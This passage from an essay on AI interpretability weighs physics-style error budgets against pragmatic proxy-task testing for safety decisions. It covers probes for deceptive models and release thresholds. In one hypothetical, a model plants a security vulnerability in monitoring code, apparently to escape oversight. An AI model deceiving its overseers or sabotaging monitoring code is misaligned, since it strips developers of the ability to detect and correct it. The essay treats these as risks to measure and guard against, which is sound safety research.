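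Their main evidence is their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024 and was partly an effort to lower the reconstruction error. Looking back, they could not say what a smaller but non-zero error meant, or how small it had to be. They learned much more from trying the autoencoders on practical tasks, where they were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. They could not have learned this from an error bar on the reconstruction score.

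The work on steering Sonnet 4.5 supports the same view. The best method used a single pair of prompts, sparse autoencoders did not beat it, and the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda calls it narrow to try to reverse-engineer a model so completely that researchers can say "for sure there's no deception there".

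Proxy tasks can also test understanding. Nanda and colleagues suggest predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop an unwanted behaviour, and they also count the blind search for a hidden objective as a proxy task. If researchers can use a circuit to make such predictions correctly, it deserves some trust even if nobody has varied the ablation method or retrained anything with new seeds.

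The time needed for a full error budget is a serious objection to it. If Seryakov is right that a budget makes a study take ten times as long, a team could try ten tools on a proxy task in the time it takes to write a budget for one. When a developer can deploy a tool, count its successes and withdraw it the next day if it fails, counting takes less work and is more convincing than a list of estimated shifts.

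A useful error budget need not be complete. Suppose the upper limit on the rate of deception is 3 in 8,000, the threshold for release is 1 in 1,000, and the unexamined sources of error could at most double the limit. Doubling it would give 3 in 4,000, still below the threshold, so examining those sources would not change the decision. If they could triple the limit, it would exceed the threshold, and they would be worth examining.

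The pragmatic approach also needs some of the physicists' checks. Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy task will fit its quirks, and they advise regularly asking how the task could diverge from the real goal and what would happen on different data. The answers form a list much like the first column of an error budget, but a budget also requires an estimate of each effect's size.

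### When nobody can check the outcome in time

The pragmatic argument is strongest when mistakes show up soon and do limited damage, as with a spam monitor, where users complain about what it misses. The argument is weaker for a probe meant to detect a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious harm, because the first informative failure may be that harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones, and the same division is useful here. Developers can use deployment as part of the test if they can undo the harm, but otherwise they need the evidence before deploying.

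Proxy tasks are still the best source of such evidence, but someone has to estimate how far their results carry over. Nanda and colleagues accept that today's models differ in many ways from the future models they care about. When the available proxy tasks are very limited, they usually prefer to wait for more capable models that allow better tasks. A researcher can work on another project while waiting, but a developer with a release date has to delay the release or act on a figure from a poor proxy. If the developer uses that figure, extrapolation may be the largest source of uncertainty in the error budget.

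Explanations of past behaviour can be equally hard to check. Nanda imagines a model that has put a major security vulnerability into important monitoring code. It may have been trying to escape oversight or may have been confused. He doubts that people will respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. The true explanation isn't known, but the two candidates lead to different predictions. If the model was confused, a clearer description of the code should prevent the mistake. If it was trying to escape oversight, the vulnerability should disappear when the code monitors something unrelated to the model. An investigator can run both tests many times and report the rates with uncertainties, along with any explanations the tests don't rule out.

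The people who make a safety decision often did not make the measurement it relies on. Lan and colleagues argue that safety-critical fields such as medicine underuse interpretability findings because the people responsible cannot certify that the findings are valid. A regulator or release committee that can't rerun months of experiments can still ask how many cases the researchers examined, what share of known positives the method caught, how different those positives were from the cases of concern, and which kinds of behaviour nobody tested. The answers would fit in a much shorter table than the one the muon physicists published. If the developer cannot say what share of known positives the method caught, the absence of detections should not count in favour of release, and the case for safety has to rest on something else, such as evidence that the model is not capable of the harm.
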